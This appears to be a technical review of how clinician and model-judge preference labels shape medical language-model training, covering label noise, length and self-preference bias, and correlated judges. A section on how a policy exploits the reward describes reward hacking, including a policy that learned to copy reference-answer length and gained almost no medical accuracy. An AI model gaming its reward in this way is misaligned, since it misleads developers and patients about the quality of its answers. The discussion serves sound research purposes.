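Suppose a careless judge reports the clinician's choice but gets it backwards with probability ρ, whatever the pair. Let Δ be the true reward difference between A and B, so that a clinician picks A with probability σ(Δ). A label can favour A because the clinician chose A and the judge reported it correctly, with probability (1 − ρ)σ(Δ), or because the clinician chose B and the judge flipped it, with probability ρ(1 − σ(Δ)). Adding the two gives:

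P(label favours A) = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)σ(Δ)

If ρ is below 0.5, this probability is above 0.5 exactly when σ(Δ) is. With enough labels, the learned reward is therefore still higher for the better answer.

However, label errors shrink the margin. If eight clinicians in ten would choose A, the true reward gap is 1.39. With an error rate of ρ = 0.2, 68% of the labels favour A, and the reward model learns a gap of ln(0.68/0.32), or 0.75. Large gaps shrink more. If 99 clinicians in 100 would choose A, the true gap is 4.6, but the learned gap is only 1.35, about the same as the true gap for an eight-to-two split. No learned gap can exceed 1.39 at this error rate. Developers can offset some of the shrinkage by lowering τ, the weight of the KL penalty, but this scales all gaps by the same factor and does not restore their original proportions.

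Flips also raise the number of labels needed to measure Δ. Near a tie, σ(Δ) is about ½ + Δ/4, so with flips the share of labels favouring A is about ½ + (1 − 2ρ)Δ/4. Flips multiply the share's distance from ½ by 1 − 2ρ but leave its sampling error at about 1/(2√n) for n labels. To measure Δ as precisely as before, developers need 1/(1 − 2ρ)² times as many labels, which is about 2.8 times as many at ρ = 0.2 and 25 times as many at ρ = 0.4. For the 99-to-1 pair, they need about 46 times as many at ρ = 0.2, because almost all the labels that favour B are now mistakes.

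If developers know ρ, they can undo the shrinkage. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the correction for direct preference optimization (DPO):

corrected loss = [(1 − ρ) × loss(label) − ρ × loss(reversed label)] / (1 − 2ρ)

Averaged over the flips, this equals the loss that correct labels would have given. The denominator is zero at ρ = 0.5, where the labels contain no information. The guide puts most real annotation noise between 5% and 20%. In practice nobody knows the rate exactly, so *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) tries several values and keeps the one that works best on data left out of training (cross-validation).

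Experiments broadly agree with the formula. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced training labels with random ones and tested the reward models on RewardBench, a general benchmark on which guessing scores 50%. Accuracy was 80% with a quarter of the labels randomised, 76% with half, 72% with three quarters and 53% with all of them. A random label is right about half the time, so randomising three quarters of the labels is roughly the same as flipping 37.5% of them. When two responses are nearly tied, this leaves each label with a sixteenth of its original information, yet the reward model still learned a good deal. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) also found that reward models were fairly robust to flipped labels, although their confidence changed.

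Real errors are less evenly spread. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew labels from the Bradley–Terry model, in which errors are more common when the two responses have similar rewards. About a third of 300,000 labels contradicted the true rewards. The results followed the same trend as with noiseless labels, though slightly less closely, and the paper suggests that noisy labels require more comparisons before the trend is clear.

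*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) notes that standard corrections for label errors assume the same error rate for all pairs, which suits preference data poorly. In its data, the 20% of pairs with the weakest measured preference clearly harmed the reward model, and reversing the labels identified as incorrect improved performance. This suggests that labels on some pairs were wrong more than half the time, so a reward model trained on them would no longer learn the correct ranking.

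Accuracy on labelled pairs can also hide damage from random label errors. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) found that, in simulated control tasks, rewards learned from partly mislabelled preferences matched the true reward better on the training data than rewards learned from correct labels, but worse on the behaviour that appeared during reinforcement learning.

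### Errors that more labels do not remove

Suppose again that eight in ten clinicians prefer A, the short reply that sends the woman with the headache for care today. A judge that favours long answers picks A only 40% of the time. The margin of error around that 40% is about ten percentage points with 100 labels on such pairs, and about one point with 10,000. The extra labels make the learned reward more precise, but they centre it on a lead of 0.41 for B, when the clinicians' votes imply a lead of 1.39 for A.

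Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, separate the two kinds of error. For training on synthetic labels alone, their formula gives the average squared error of a training step as:

B² + V/N

The error is B² + V/N, where B is the judge's bias, V is the variance of a single label, and N is the number of labels. With B = 0.2 and V = 1, the error is 0.05 at 100 labels and 0.0401 at 10,000, and it never falls below 0.04. Unbiased clinician labels with the same variance would reach 0.04 at 25 labels. If the bias were only 0.02, matching an unlimited number of synthetic labels would take 2,500 clinician labels. Developers can also use some clinician labels to estimate the bias and subtract it, as Xia and colleagues propose.

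### A warning sign the judge ignores

Suppose that 4% of a developer's pairs turn on a warning sign, such as jaw pain on chewing, and that the two answers are otherwise equally good. Clinicians pick the answer that heeds the sign 95% of the time. The judge ignores the sign, so it agrees with the clinicians on only half of these pairs. It agrees with them on 90% of the rest. Overall agreement is:

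0.96 × 90% + 0.04 × 50% = 88.4%

If the judge had handled the sign as well as everything else, its agreement would have been 90%. A test on 500 random pairs could easily miss the difference because its margin of error is almost three points. A test on fifty pairs where the preference depends on the sign would probably reveal it, since the judge's agreement on those pairs is 50% instead of 90%.

In the judge's labels, heeding the sign makes no difference to which answer wins, so the reward model learns to give no extra reward for it. From the clinicians' labels, it would have learned a reward gap of ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, between answers that heed the sign and answers that don't. The table uses the policy-training multiplier, e^(gap/τ), with τ = 0.5 and a starting model that heeds the sign in 30% of its answers.

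| Source of labels | Agreement with clinicians | Learned gap in favour of heeding the sign | Trained policy heeds the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | not applicable | 2.94 | 99% |
| Judge with random errors on all pairs | 88.4% | 1.70 | 93% |
| Judge that ignores the sign | 88.4% | 0 | 30% |
| Judge that ignores the sign and favours length | 87.7% | −0.80 | 8% |

The two judges in the middle rows agree with clinicians equally often, but one leads to a policy that nearly always heeds the sign and the other leads to no improvement. In the last row, the answer that heeds the sign is usually shorter, as answer A was, and the judge's bias toward length gives the longer answer a lead of 0.8. The judge's agreement with clinicians drops by less than a point, but the share of the policy's answers that heed the sign falls from 30% to 8%.

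### How a policy exploits the reward

The last row is a simple case of reward hacking. Policy training favours answers with high scores, and an answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Suppose the quality of the policy's answers and the reward model's errors are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. Of the extra reward gained by selecting high-scoring answers, 1²/(1² + 0.5²), or 80%, is real quality and the rest is error. Later in training, the policy's answers may be more alike in quality. If the standard deviation of quality falls to 0.25 and that of the errors stays at 0.5, only 20% of the extra reward is real quality.

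Reward hacking can arise from the way developers build preference pairs, even without a model judge. Mohammadizadehsamakosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Fine-Grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs*, found such a case when they trained models to answer questions about medical images. Because expert comparisons are expensive, developers commonly treat a dataset's reference answer as the preferred one and the model's own answer as the rejected one. The references tend to be shorter and more structured, so a model can often tell the preferred answer from the rejected one without using the medical content.

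With such pairs, DPO trained the policy to copy the references' length. The policy became better at ranking preferred answers above rejected ones, but it gained little medical accuracy. Its accuracy on open-ended questions from SLAKE, a dataset of questions about scans, rose only from 47.5% before training to 47.8% after.

The researchers then built pairs from the model's own answers by changing only the clinically decisive words, such as "left" to "right". Both answers in a pair therefore had the same style, and training on these pairs raised accuracy on the same questions to 55.4%. The method did not help on open-ended questions from VQA-RAD, a radiology dataset with shorter answers, where accuracy was 40.5% before training and 39.5% after. Still, the SLAKE result is a good reason to suspect pairs like PrivMedChat's, in which one reply comes from a doctor and the other from a small model.

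### Length and style

Short answers won in those medical pairs, but model judges usually favour long ones. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising US physicians. The same models then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model had written them. After controlling for the model that wrote the answer and the answer's position in the list, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places in the ranking. In simulated consultations, the rise was between 1.66 and 3.00 places. Some of this preference may be deserved, since a longer answer can contain more of what a physician needs.

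*The Unreliable Judges*, which compared six language models with 71 human experts, gives better evidence that judges reward length for its own sake. When the researchers paired answers with the wrong questions, the models still gave high scores to long answers but not to short ones. The models' scores also rose and fell with answer length and variety of vocabulary, whereas the experts' scores did not.

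A reward model trained on labels that favour longer answers will learn to reward length unless the training pairs include enough long answers that lose. If the longer answer is also the more complete one in most pairs, the model's agreement with clinicians will still look good. The problem appears when the policy learns to add length without adding anything useful.

### Self-preference and preference leakage

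Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers more than their quality deserves. It is hard to measure because a strong model's own answers may actually be the best. To separate self-preference from quality, Ansari and colleagues compared different judges' rankings of the same answer. They took the average rank from the seven other judges and subtracted the rank from the model that wrote it. All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average, ranging from 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

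The method slightly overstates the effect, because a judge that moves its own answer up must move others down. If all eight judges did this equally, the real shift would be about 1.07 places. The judges were not told who wrote each answer, so hiding the names would not fix the problem. Revealing them reduced the average shift by only 0.09 places.

The judges may be responding to a familiar style or way of reasoning. This is not obviously unfair, because a model presumably applies the same standard when it writes answers and when it judges them. For medical training, it matters whether clinicians share that standard, and Ansari and colleagues have not yet completed their physician review.

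Rubrics reduce self-preference but do not remove it. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) had 12 models mark their own and one another's answers on HealthBench. It compared each judge's marks with a majority vote of five models and allowed for the judge's general leniency. GPT-5 gave itself about 4 extra points out of 100, and the smallest Gemma model nearly 11. The Llama models showed no strong bias. Self-preference was stronger on criteria about emergency referrals and communication than on criteria about accuracy. A model that grades its own reply to the woman with the headache may therefore be least reliable in judging whether the reply sends her for care in time.

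Buckley and colleagues' null result for GPT-5 and two other frontier judges on GRAND-ROUNDS is based on average scores, which can hide a bias that shows up in rankings. In Ansari and colleagues' data, for example, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points out of 5 lower than other judges did, but it ranked them above 94% of competing answers, so it was evidently even harsher on those.

That cannot be the whole explanation, since Pombal and colleagues found self-preference in GPT-5's scores. Some GRAND-ROUNDS rubrics check the answer against a known diagnosis, so the judge's preferences have less influence on the score. One of the four tasks also had only six cases. The null result is therefore useful evidence about those judges on those tasks, but weak evidence that a judge can be trusted to compare its own open-ended advice with another model's.

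The effect of a judge's self-preference on training depends on which models wrote the answers in each pair. If the judge's own model wrote one answer and another model wrote the other, self-preference affects the label directly. If the policy wrote both, a preference for one model over another cancels out, but a preference for a particular style still affects the label. The judge tends to choose the answer that reads more like its own writing, so the policy gradually learns to write like the judge.

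Preference leakage is a similar bias that arises when the judge is related to the model that generated the answers or the data used to train the model that wrote them. Pombal and colleagues cite a 2025 paper in which Li and colleagues found that judges can favour models trained on data those judges generated. A developer can easily create this situation by using the same model to write the answers a policy learns to imitate, label the preference pairs and test the result. The test score could then rise simply because the policy has become more like the judge.

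Ansari and colleagues found that judges ranked their own family's two answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. This average includes each judge's ranking of its own answer, so it does not measure how much judges favour answers from related models. Using unrelated models for generating, labelling and testing is safer, but only if their errors are also unrelated.

### When several judges share a mistake

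Averaging several judges removes errors that differ between them and keeps errors they share. If k judges have equally variable errors with a correlation of r between each pair, their average is as precise as the average of this many independent judges:

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If the correlation between judges' errors is r = 0.6, five judges are equivalent to 5/3.4, or about 1.5, independent ones. Even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 1/0.6, or about 1.7. If two judges are each wrong on 10% of pairs, this correlation means that the second is wrong on 64% of the pairs the first gets wrong, compared with 10% if their errors were independent.

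Correlations this high occur in practice. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs with trusted labels. The correlation was 0.56 on RewardBench and 0.60 on the safety comparisons in PKU-SafeRLHF, so the three judges together provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent ones. On PKU-SafeRLHF, their majority vote was right 68% of the time, slightly below their average individual accuracy of 71%. These were not medical comparisons, but the four judges in Afrasyab's study of missing patient information also approved many of the same answers that clinicians had rejected.

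Using judges from different companies does not necessarily help. On RewardBench, Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between strong judges from different providers and 0.40 among three Gemini models. The correlation between strong judges and smaller open models was only 0.07. Adding five small models to six strong ones doubled the number of effectively independent judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the small models also made more errors, and the majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

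In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found a similar result on a general language task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Nine judges from seven model families were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94% accuracy by majority vote, but the panel reached 72.0%, and its best judge reached 71.8% alone. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong about 9% of the time.

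A low overall correlation between judges' errors does little to rule out shared errors in rare cases. Hossain and colleagues show that when errors are concentrated in a small group of judges, the measured correlation can fall even as majority decisions become less reliable. In the warning-sign example, the errors of five judges could be unrelated on 96% of the pairs, while all five ignore the same sign on the other 4%. Averaging their labels would improve accuracy on the 96% but would not correct the shared error on the rest.

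### Clinicians' systematic errors

The same formulas apply to clinicians. If they read the start of a long answer carefully and skim the rest, a wrong dose near the end changes few of their choices, so the reward model learns almost no penalty for it. More labels from equally hurried clinicians would not fix this. ClinAlign used a few minutes of physician time per question, which makes hurried reading plausible but does not show that it affected the labels. Direct measurements of this effect are hard to find.

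Clinicians may also prefer fluent answers. If six in ten choose the more fluent of two medically equal answers, the reward model learns to score the fluent one 0.41 higher. With τ = 0.5, training then multiplies the odds of the fluent answer by 2.25. This does little harm when the answers are equally sound. But if clinicians barely notice a medical flaw, so that it lowers an answer's reward by only 0.2, a fluent answer with the flaw will score higher than a plain one without it.

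It is less clear how much clinicians favour such surface qualities. Clinicians in Elhassan and colleagues' study tended to choose longer answers, which might also have been more complete, but the experts in *The Unreliable Judges* did not give longer answers higher scores. The trade publication DHInsights reports a Stanford comparison in which survey participants gave AI answers to 59 clinical questions 3.96 out of 5 and clinicians' answers 3.05, and it suggests length as a reason. This is only indirect evidence about clinicians because the study measured patients' satisfaction.

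Clinicians' errors may be more varied than those of model judges. In Kohli's study, the human annotators' votes were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. However, these annotators were not clinicians, and Kohli treated the human majority as correct, so mistakes that most annotators made did not count as errors. This may make the annotators look more independent than they were.

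The same difficulty arises whenever developers compare a model judge of medical answers with clinicians. Suppose hurried clinicians choose the wrong answer in 3% of pairs because they miss an error near its end, and the model chooses correctly in those pairs. Its correct choices lower its agreement with the clinicians by three percentage points.

Buckley and colleagues suggest studying such habits by training separate judges on different panels' scores and comparing them on the same answers. Comparing judges trained on generalists' and specialists' scores, for example, could reveal what one group overlooks and the other notices, but not a mistake that both groups make. To find shared mistakes, developers need pairs in which they already know the right choice, such as two copies of an answer with a wrong dose inserted near the end of one. They should give these pairs to both the clinicians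 and the model judge.

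## Training results with human and synthetic feedback

The best-controlled way to measure what is lost by using synthetic labels would be to have clinicians and a model judge label the same medical answer pairs, then train two policies that differ only in which labels they were trained on. Researchers have run close equivalents outside medicine, but medical studies have mostly varied something else, such as who wrote the rubric or which model produced the labels.

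### Summaries and general conversation

The comparison by Lee and colleagues, first released in 2023, is still the standard one, although its models are now several generations old. It covers summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful replies and giving harmless replies. For each task, people had already compared pairs of answers, and a large Google model, PaLM 2 L, labelled the same pairs. The researchers trained one reward model on each set of labels, then used each reward model to train a copy of the smallest PaLM 2 model. Human raters judged the resulting policies against the starting model.

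| Task | Reward model accuracy, human labels | Reward model accuracy, AI labels | RLHF policy | RLAIF policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 79.3% | 74.2% | preferred to the starting model 73% of the time | 71% |
| Helpful replies | 76.0% | 67.8% | preferred 64% of the time | 63% |
| Harmless replies | 72.1% | 69.7% | harmless 76% of the time | 88% |

When raters compared the RLAIF and RLHF policies directly, they preferred the RLAIF policy 50% of the time on summaries and 52% of the time on helpful replies, neither distinguishable from a tie. However, the reward models trained on AI labels were two to eight percentage points less accurate at predicting held-out human labels than those trained on human labels.

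Some of that gap comes from the test itself, because the human-label reward model learned from the same pool of raters whose labels it had to predict, but the gap still reflects a real difference in what the reward models learned. Two people comparing summaries agree on roughly 75% of pairs. If they depart from the typical verdict equally often, each matches it about 85% of the time, so even a reward model that always predicted the typical verdict would score only about 85%. The human-label model scored 79.3%, fairly close to that ceiling, and the AI-label model is about twice as far below it.

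A reward model's accuracy was a poor guide to the quality of the policy trained with it. When PaLM 2 L labelled summaries with a short prompt, the reward model reached 77.9% accuracy. A more detailed prompt that asked for reasoning before the label gave 74.2% but led to the better policy. Lee and colleagues conclude that the real test of a reward model is to train a policy with it and have people judge the answers.

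The weakest judge, the smallest PaLM 2 model, matched human choices on only 62.7% of a set of clear-cut summary pairs. The reward model trained on its labels matched 66.4% of held-out human labels, and raters preferred the resulting policy to the starting model 68% of the time, close to the 71% for the policy trained with the large judge. A reward model can be more accurate than its labels if much of the labels' error is random, and this judge's errors may have been mostly random.

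Length accounts for part of the improvement. Summaries from both trained policies averaged just over 160 characters, compared with 132 for the starting model. After correcting for length, raters' preference over the starting model fell to 61% for RLHF and 59% for RLAIF. Training a reward model on human and synthetic labels together gave no improvement over human labels alone.

The RLHF policy also reflects some AI feedback, so the two policies are more alike than one might expect from their names. To choose the final version of each, the researchers took four candidates from different points in training, had a language model compare their answers with the starting model's, and inspected about a dozen examples by hand.

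Synthetic labels did better than human ones on harmlessness. The human labels may have been inconsistent, since even the reward model trained on them predicted only 72% of the held-out human labels. But raters marked each reply only as harmless or harmful, and an evasive reply can easily be marked harmless. If the woman with the headache received a polite refusal to discuss medical matters, an ordinary rater might well call it harmless, though she would still not know that she could lose her sight.

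The comparison cannot settle whether synthetic labels preserve expert clinical judgment, and repeating it with newer models would not change that. A rater can check two summaries against the original post, but comparing two replies about a headache requires already knowing that jaw pain on chewing matters. In these experiments, ordinary raters both supplied the human labels and judged the policies, so a mistake that such raters overlook would not have shown up at either stage.

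Two policies can also tie in overall preference despite a serious difference between them. Suppose 4% of medical questions depend on a warning sign, and the RLAIF policy loses all of those comparisons but wins half of the rest. It would still win 48% overall. Lee and colleagues' length-corrected figure for summaries was 47%, and they treat the policies as comparable, which is reasonable for summaries. They do not extend this conclusion to medicine. In their impact statement, they recommend treating carefully trained human experts as the gold standard there.

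### Human labels with and without help

A more recent study, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), suggests that human checking can add much more than Lee and colleagues found, but only when the checkers have good information. The researchers assembled 40 million preference pairs from public sources and trained reward models on the 26 million that passed their checks. To see which checks mattered, they started from a reward model trained on a small, carefully filtered set, added a random sample of other pairs, and compared ways of choosing which to keep.

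Filtering by a group of language models raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could easily be chance, while human filtering raised it by 2.3 points. Showing the language models similar examples that people had already labelled added 0.9 points.

A second experiment shows that the large advantage of human judgment in these figures depended heavily on the annotators' working conditions. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the reward model's score by 0.4 points, from 71.0 to 71.4. The gain was 1.1 points when annotators also had a model-written description of what the user wanted and how to judge the answers, and 3.2 points when they also followed a detailed protocol and used search engines and language models to help check facts and code. The starting scores for the three samples of pairs differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point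 gain may not be real.

Most preference labels come from people working in roughly the unaided condition. The best labels in this study were also human, since a person made the final decision, but that person had read a model's guidance and could ask another model for help. The description "human-labelled" is therefore a poor guide to a dataset's quality.

Clinicians might do better unaided than these annotators, because they know things that other people have to look up. But a hurried physician with no reference material may do much worse than the same physician with a guideline open. If an experiment found clinicians' labels no better than synthetic ones, the write-up would need to include how much time and what reference material the clinicians had.

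Liu and colleagues also found that more data did not make up for poor filtering. Adding 12 million unfiltered pairs did not improve the starting reward model, but about 290,000 filtered pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter reward model to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. Because language models had labelled much of the public data, the researchers see this as a warning about synthetic labels. It is weaker evidence than it seems, because the pairs came from more than 40 sources with different standards for a good answer, and mixing incompatible standards could have the same effect. The benchmarks were also general rather than medical, and the researchers acknowledge that their model judges may have been too weak.

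### Rubrics written by physicians and by models

HealthBench allows a more direct medical comparison, because physicians wrote a rubric for each of its conversations. *Rubrics as Rewards* used about 3,500 of the conversations to train a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and held out 1,000 others for testing. In the versions with rubrics, GPT-4o-mini judged each answer against the whole rubric and gave it one rating from 1 to 10, which became the reward. The same judge then scored the trained models' answers to the held-out conversations against the physicians' rubrics.

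| Source of the training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of experts' answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's overall rating | 23.9% |
| Judge's overall rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Synthetic rubrics written without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubrics | 34.8% |
| Synthetic rubrics written from reference answers | 35.9% |

The policy trained on synthetic rubrics based on reference answers did as well as the one trained on physicians' rubrics. Its 1.1-point lead is probably not meaningful, since another experiment in the same paper, with what appear to be the same kind of rubrics, gave 37.2%. The near-tie is more impressive than the scores alone indicate, because the test used rubrics written by HealthBench's physicians. The policy trained on physicians' rubrics was therefore tested on the same kind of rubrics it had trained on, yet scored no higher.

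However, this does not show that the expert is unnecessary, because the reference answers carried expert knowledge into the rubrics. In an example from another of the paper's datasets, a 65 kg man has severely acidic blood, and the task is to decide how much sodium bicarbonate to give him in the first four hours. The usual formula multiplies his base deficit of 40 by his weight and by 0.3, which gives 780 milliequivalents. The reference answer recommends only about 150 to begin with, because correcting the acidity too fast is dangerous. The rubric awards 5 points for recommending about 150 and 4 for explaining the partial correction. A model writing the rubric from the question alone might have rewarded the full 780.

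Scores depended heavily on how the researchers used the experts' answers. A policy trained to imitate them scored 20.4%. Training led to 31.7% when the judge had a reference answer while rating the policy's own attempts, and to 35.9% when the references were turned into explicit criteria. One reason may be that physicians' answers leave out much of what HealthBench rewards. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) found that the physician-written answers in HealthBench do not score highly on its rubrics. A physician might well send the woman with the headache something like the three-sentence answer A, which earned only 24 of the 50 points on the long rubric described earlier. A model that imitates A learns to be brief, while one that writes a rubric from it learns that the answer should name arteritis and send her for care today, and can add other criteria.

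The need for references also seems to depend on which model writes the rubrics. The policy that scored 32.0% in the table was trained on rubrics from o3-mini, a fairly small reasoning model. When GPT-4o wrote the rubrics, again without references, the policy scored 34.2%, only 0.6 points below the policy trained on physicians' rubrics. The paper concludes that expert guidance is crucial, but its GPT-4o result makes that less certain. Today's models have more medical knowledge than GPT-4o did, so references may be even less necessary for ordinary questions. They could still be necessary where good practice departs from the textbook rule, as with the bicarbonate.

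The small policy limits what the experiment can show. It still scored only about 35%, so any reasonable rubric would reward it for adding obvious missing content. The finer distinctions that physicians draw may affect training only once a policy has the basics right. The automated grader is also a problem because GPT-4o-mini supplied both the rewards and the final scores. If it misses wrong doses, for example, it would miss them in every row of the table. And as research on checklists suggests, a higher HealthBench score does not necessarily mean a better answer for the patient.

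Tkachenko and colleagues tested a stronger policy, Qwen3.5-9B, which they trained on 1,204 HealthBench conversations using Rubricon, a method for writing rubrics without human labels. Judging from the reported differences, the policy's score on held-out physicians' rubrics rose from about 61% to 73%, compared with 70% for the best rival synthetic method. These scores cannot be compared with those above because the conversations and the grader were different. They did not train a policy on physicians' rubrics, so the experiment does not show how close either synthetic method comes to matching them.

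For each conversation, Tkachenko and colleagues scored answers from eight leading models with the synthetic rubric and with the physicians' rubric, then compared the two rankings. The average rank correlation was 0.39, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. This is low, given that training on the synthetic rubrics raised scores on the physicians' rubrics by a fifth. The correlation was probably low because the eight answers were all fairly good and differed in small ways, whereas the policy in training still made errors that both kinds of rubric penalise. If so, synthetic rubrics may work well at first and become less reliable as the policy improves. Similarly, Lee and colleagues' less accurate reward models were good enough to improve a weak policy.

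Rubricon's way of selecting criteria could make this worse. It drops criteria that a weak model's answers meet clearly more often than a strong model's. This removes many bad criteria. But suppose the strong model writes long replies that reach the urgent advice late, and the weak one writes short replies that start with it. The method would then delete a criterion that rewards putting the advice first. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that human experts always review the finished rubrics.

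Writing criteria for each case seems to matter more than choosing between rubrics and other methods. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, using one list for every question did worse than writing a rubric for each. *G-CARL* (2026), which trains models to explain medical reports to patients, similarly found that replacing its case-specific checklists with a fixed rubric lowered performance. Of the training methods *G-CARL* compared, direct preference optimization did worst. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of covering the range of possible explanations with a set of preference pairs. That problem would affect clinicians' labels as much as synthetic ones.

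### Better synthetic labels against worse ones

Doctors often score a patient's condition or risk, such as the severity of pneumonia, by applying a published rule to facts in the patient's notes. MedCalc-Bench contains about 11,000 such problems covering 55 calculations. For each label, GPT-4 extracted the facts and a script computed the result. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) estimates that at least 27% of the test set's labels are wrong or belong to problems with no computable answer.

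Some errors affected single cases, as when GPT-4 apparently mistook a haemoglobin value for albumin. Others came from the scripts, one of which double-counted a component of the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness. Such an error can recur wherever the script is used.

To produce better labels, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro recalculate each score from the notes without seeing the original label. It could search the web for the correct rule, run code for the arithmetic, or answer that the notes lacked enough information. It made five attempts at each problem, and the researchers generally kept a label only if at least four attempts agreed. Three physicians then calculated scores for 50 cases, one physician per case. The new labels matched the physicians' scores 74% of the time, while the original labels matched them 20% of the time.

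The researchers trained two copies of Qwen3-8B on the same 4,593 problems, one with the original labels and one with the new ones, and rewarded each copy for matching its labels. Before training, the model answered 28% of the 50 physician-labelled cases correctly. After training, the copy given the original labels answered 38.4% correctly, and the copy given the new labels answered 51.9% correctly.

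This is good evidence that label quality affects what a medical model learns, but it does not compare clinicians' labels with a model's, because language models produced both sets. A stronger model with tools and voting produced the new labels, and the physicians supplied only the test.

The 13.5-point difference also overstates the effect on ordinary cases, because the researchers chose the 50 cases for sharp disagreement between the two sets of labels. The difference amounts to about seven cases. The published confidence interval of 10.6 to 16.6 points probably reflects variation between versions of the model saved during training, and a different set of 50 patients could change the result by more. The researchers also counted any case where Gemini declined to give a score as a maximal disagreement, so part of the gain may come from the model learning to say that a score cannot be calculated,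 an answer the original labels did not reward.

On all 887 test cases with new labels, the difference was smaller, with the model trained on Gemini's labels scoring 71.4% and the other 62.6%. But the researchers graded these answers against Gemini's labels, which favours the model trained on them. The two sets of labels differed on 286 of these cases. If the whole difference came from those 286, it would be about 27 points there, twice the difference measured against the physicians' answers. This could be because the physicians' cases were unusually difficult, but the model trained on Gemini's labels may also have learned some patterns specific to Gemini along with the correct rules. Ye and colleagues note that five runs of one model can all misread a rule in the same way.

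Even the poor labels improved the model by ten points, presumably because most of them were right. On the cases where the label sets disagreed most, the synthetic labels made with tools agreed with a physician about three-quarters of the time. Like the annotators in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Gemini could check its work with search and software, so the checking may have contributed as much to the results as the choice of model. However, calculating a score is easier to check than weighing two pieces of advice, because there is a published rule to look up.

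### Physicians' rules applied by models

A model judge can also apply rules that physicians have written. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Exploring LLM-based Data Annotation Strategies for Medical Dialogue Preference Alignment*, an early study of medical RLAIF. They collected 4,000 points in real consultations, each with two candidate replies, and had GPT-4 choose between the replies in three ways. In the first, GPT-4 simply picked the better reply. In the second, it scored each reply from 0 to 2 on rules from a flowchart of how a doctor should conduct a consultation. If the doctor had skipped an earlier step, credit for a later one fell to a tenth. In the third, GPT-4 wrote its own plan for each patient and judged the replies against that plan.

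The researchers trained a small Chinese model, Baichuan2-7B, on each set of labels and tested the policies on 72 simulated patients who mentioned symptoms only when asked. People scored each consultation against a checklist.

| Labels used in training | Key symptoms found | Necessary tests recommended | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 26.3% | 39.1% |
| GPT-4's own preference | 6.6% | 42.2% | 44.2% |
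| Physicians' flowchart | 24.1% | 41.1% | 56.7% |
| GPT-4's plan for each patient | 32.1% | 58.6% | 67.5% |

Training on GPT-4's own preferences made the policy ask fewer questions and give more advice. GPT-4 probably favoured replies that looked complete, and a reply that only asks a question looks incomplete. The physicians' rules reversed this systematic error. A second model, Qwen-7B, showed the same pattern. Its symptom score fell from 15.9% to 14.5% with GPT-4's preferences but rose to 25.9% with the flowchart.

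The method that used GPT-4's own plans changed the answers as well as the labels, so its success does not show that the model did not need the physicians. About 60% of pairs were tied, because the doctors in the real consultations had skipped steps that the plans required. For each tied pair, GPT-4 wrote a new reply that followed the plan, and the researchers added it to the training data as the preferred answer. The policy therefore learned from better examples, and the study cannot separate their effect from that of the labels.

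The test also rewarded thoroughness, as did the checklist on which experienced physicians scored badly, and the doctors in these consultations may sometimes have been right to skip steps. Dou and colleagues chose thoroughness for safety reasons, which is defensible, but their results therefore show only that the policy follows a protocol, and it may not match expert judgment.

Later evidence suggests that clinicians do value the extra questions. *ResidencyRL* (2026) trained Gemini 3.5 Flash in simulated clinical encounters. In a blinded comparison on 97 cases, clinicians preferred the trained model to the original overall in 87.6% of cases and preferred its information gathering in 90.7%. They found no significant difference in whether the models made things up. *ResidencyRL* presents this as confirmation that training did not harm accuracy, but 97 cases are too few to rule out a modest increase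 in errors.

*ProMedical* involves clinicians in writing the rules on a larger scale. Gemini 3 Pro drafted a rubric for each question from expert instructions and a set of examples. Clinicians corrected the rubrics in batches of 500, which then served as examples for the next round. By the end, 96.4% of rubrics passed the clinicians' review. GPT-4.1 then marked answers against the rubrics and agreed with human experts 93.2% of the time. These synthetic judgments form a training set of about 50,000 questions.

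The method ranks the answer with fewer safety violations higher, rather than adding all the criteria into one total. If two answers tie on safety, it compares their medical content, and then extras such as empathy. If a rubric for the headache question lists failing to send the woman for care today as a violation, answer B ranks below answer A however well it explains tension headaches. During policy training, the penalty for one violation is at least as large as everything an answer can earn. Optional material therefore can't outweigh urgent advice, provided that someone has listed omitting that advice as a violation.

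The resulting 8-billion-parameter reward model picked the better answer 86.6% of the time on 795 questions where physicians had judged the answers against the rubrics, compared with 76.4% for GPT-5. On 230 safety pairs, it was right 87.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% for GPT-5. So a reward model trained on synthetic labels can predict physicians' verdicts better than a much larger general model.

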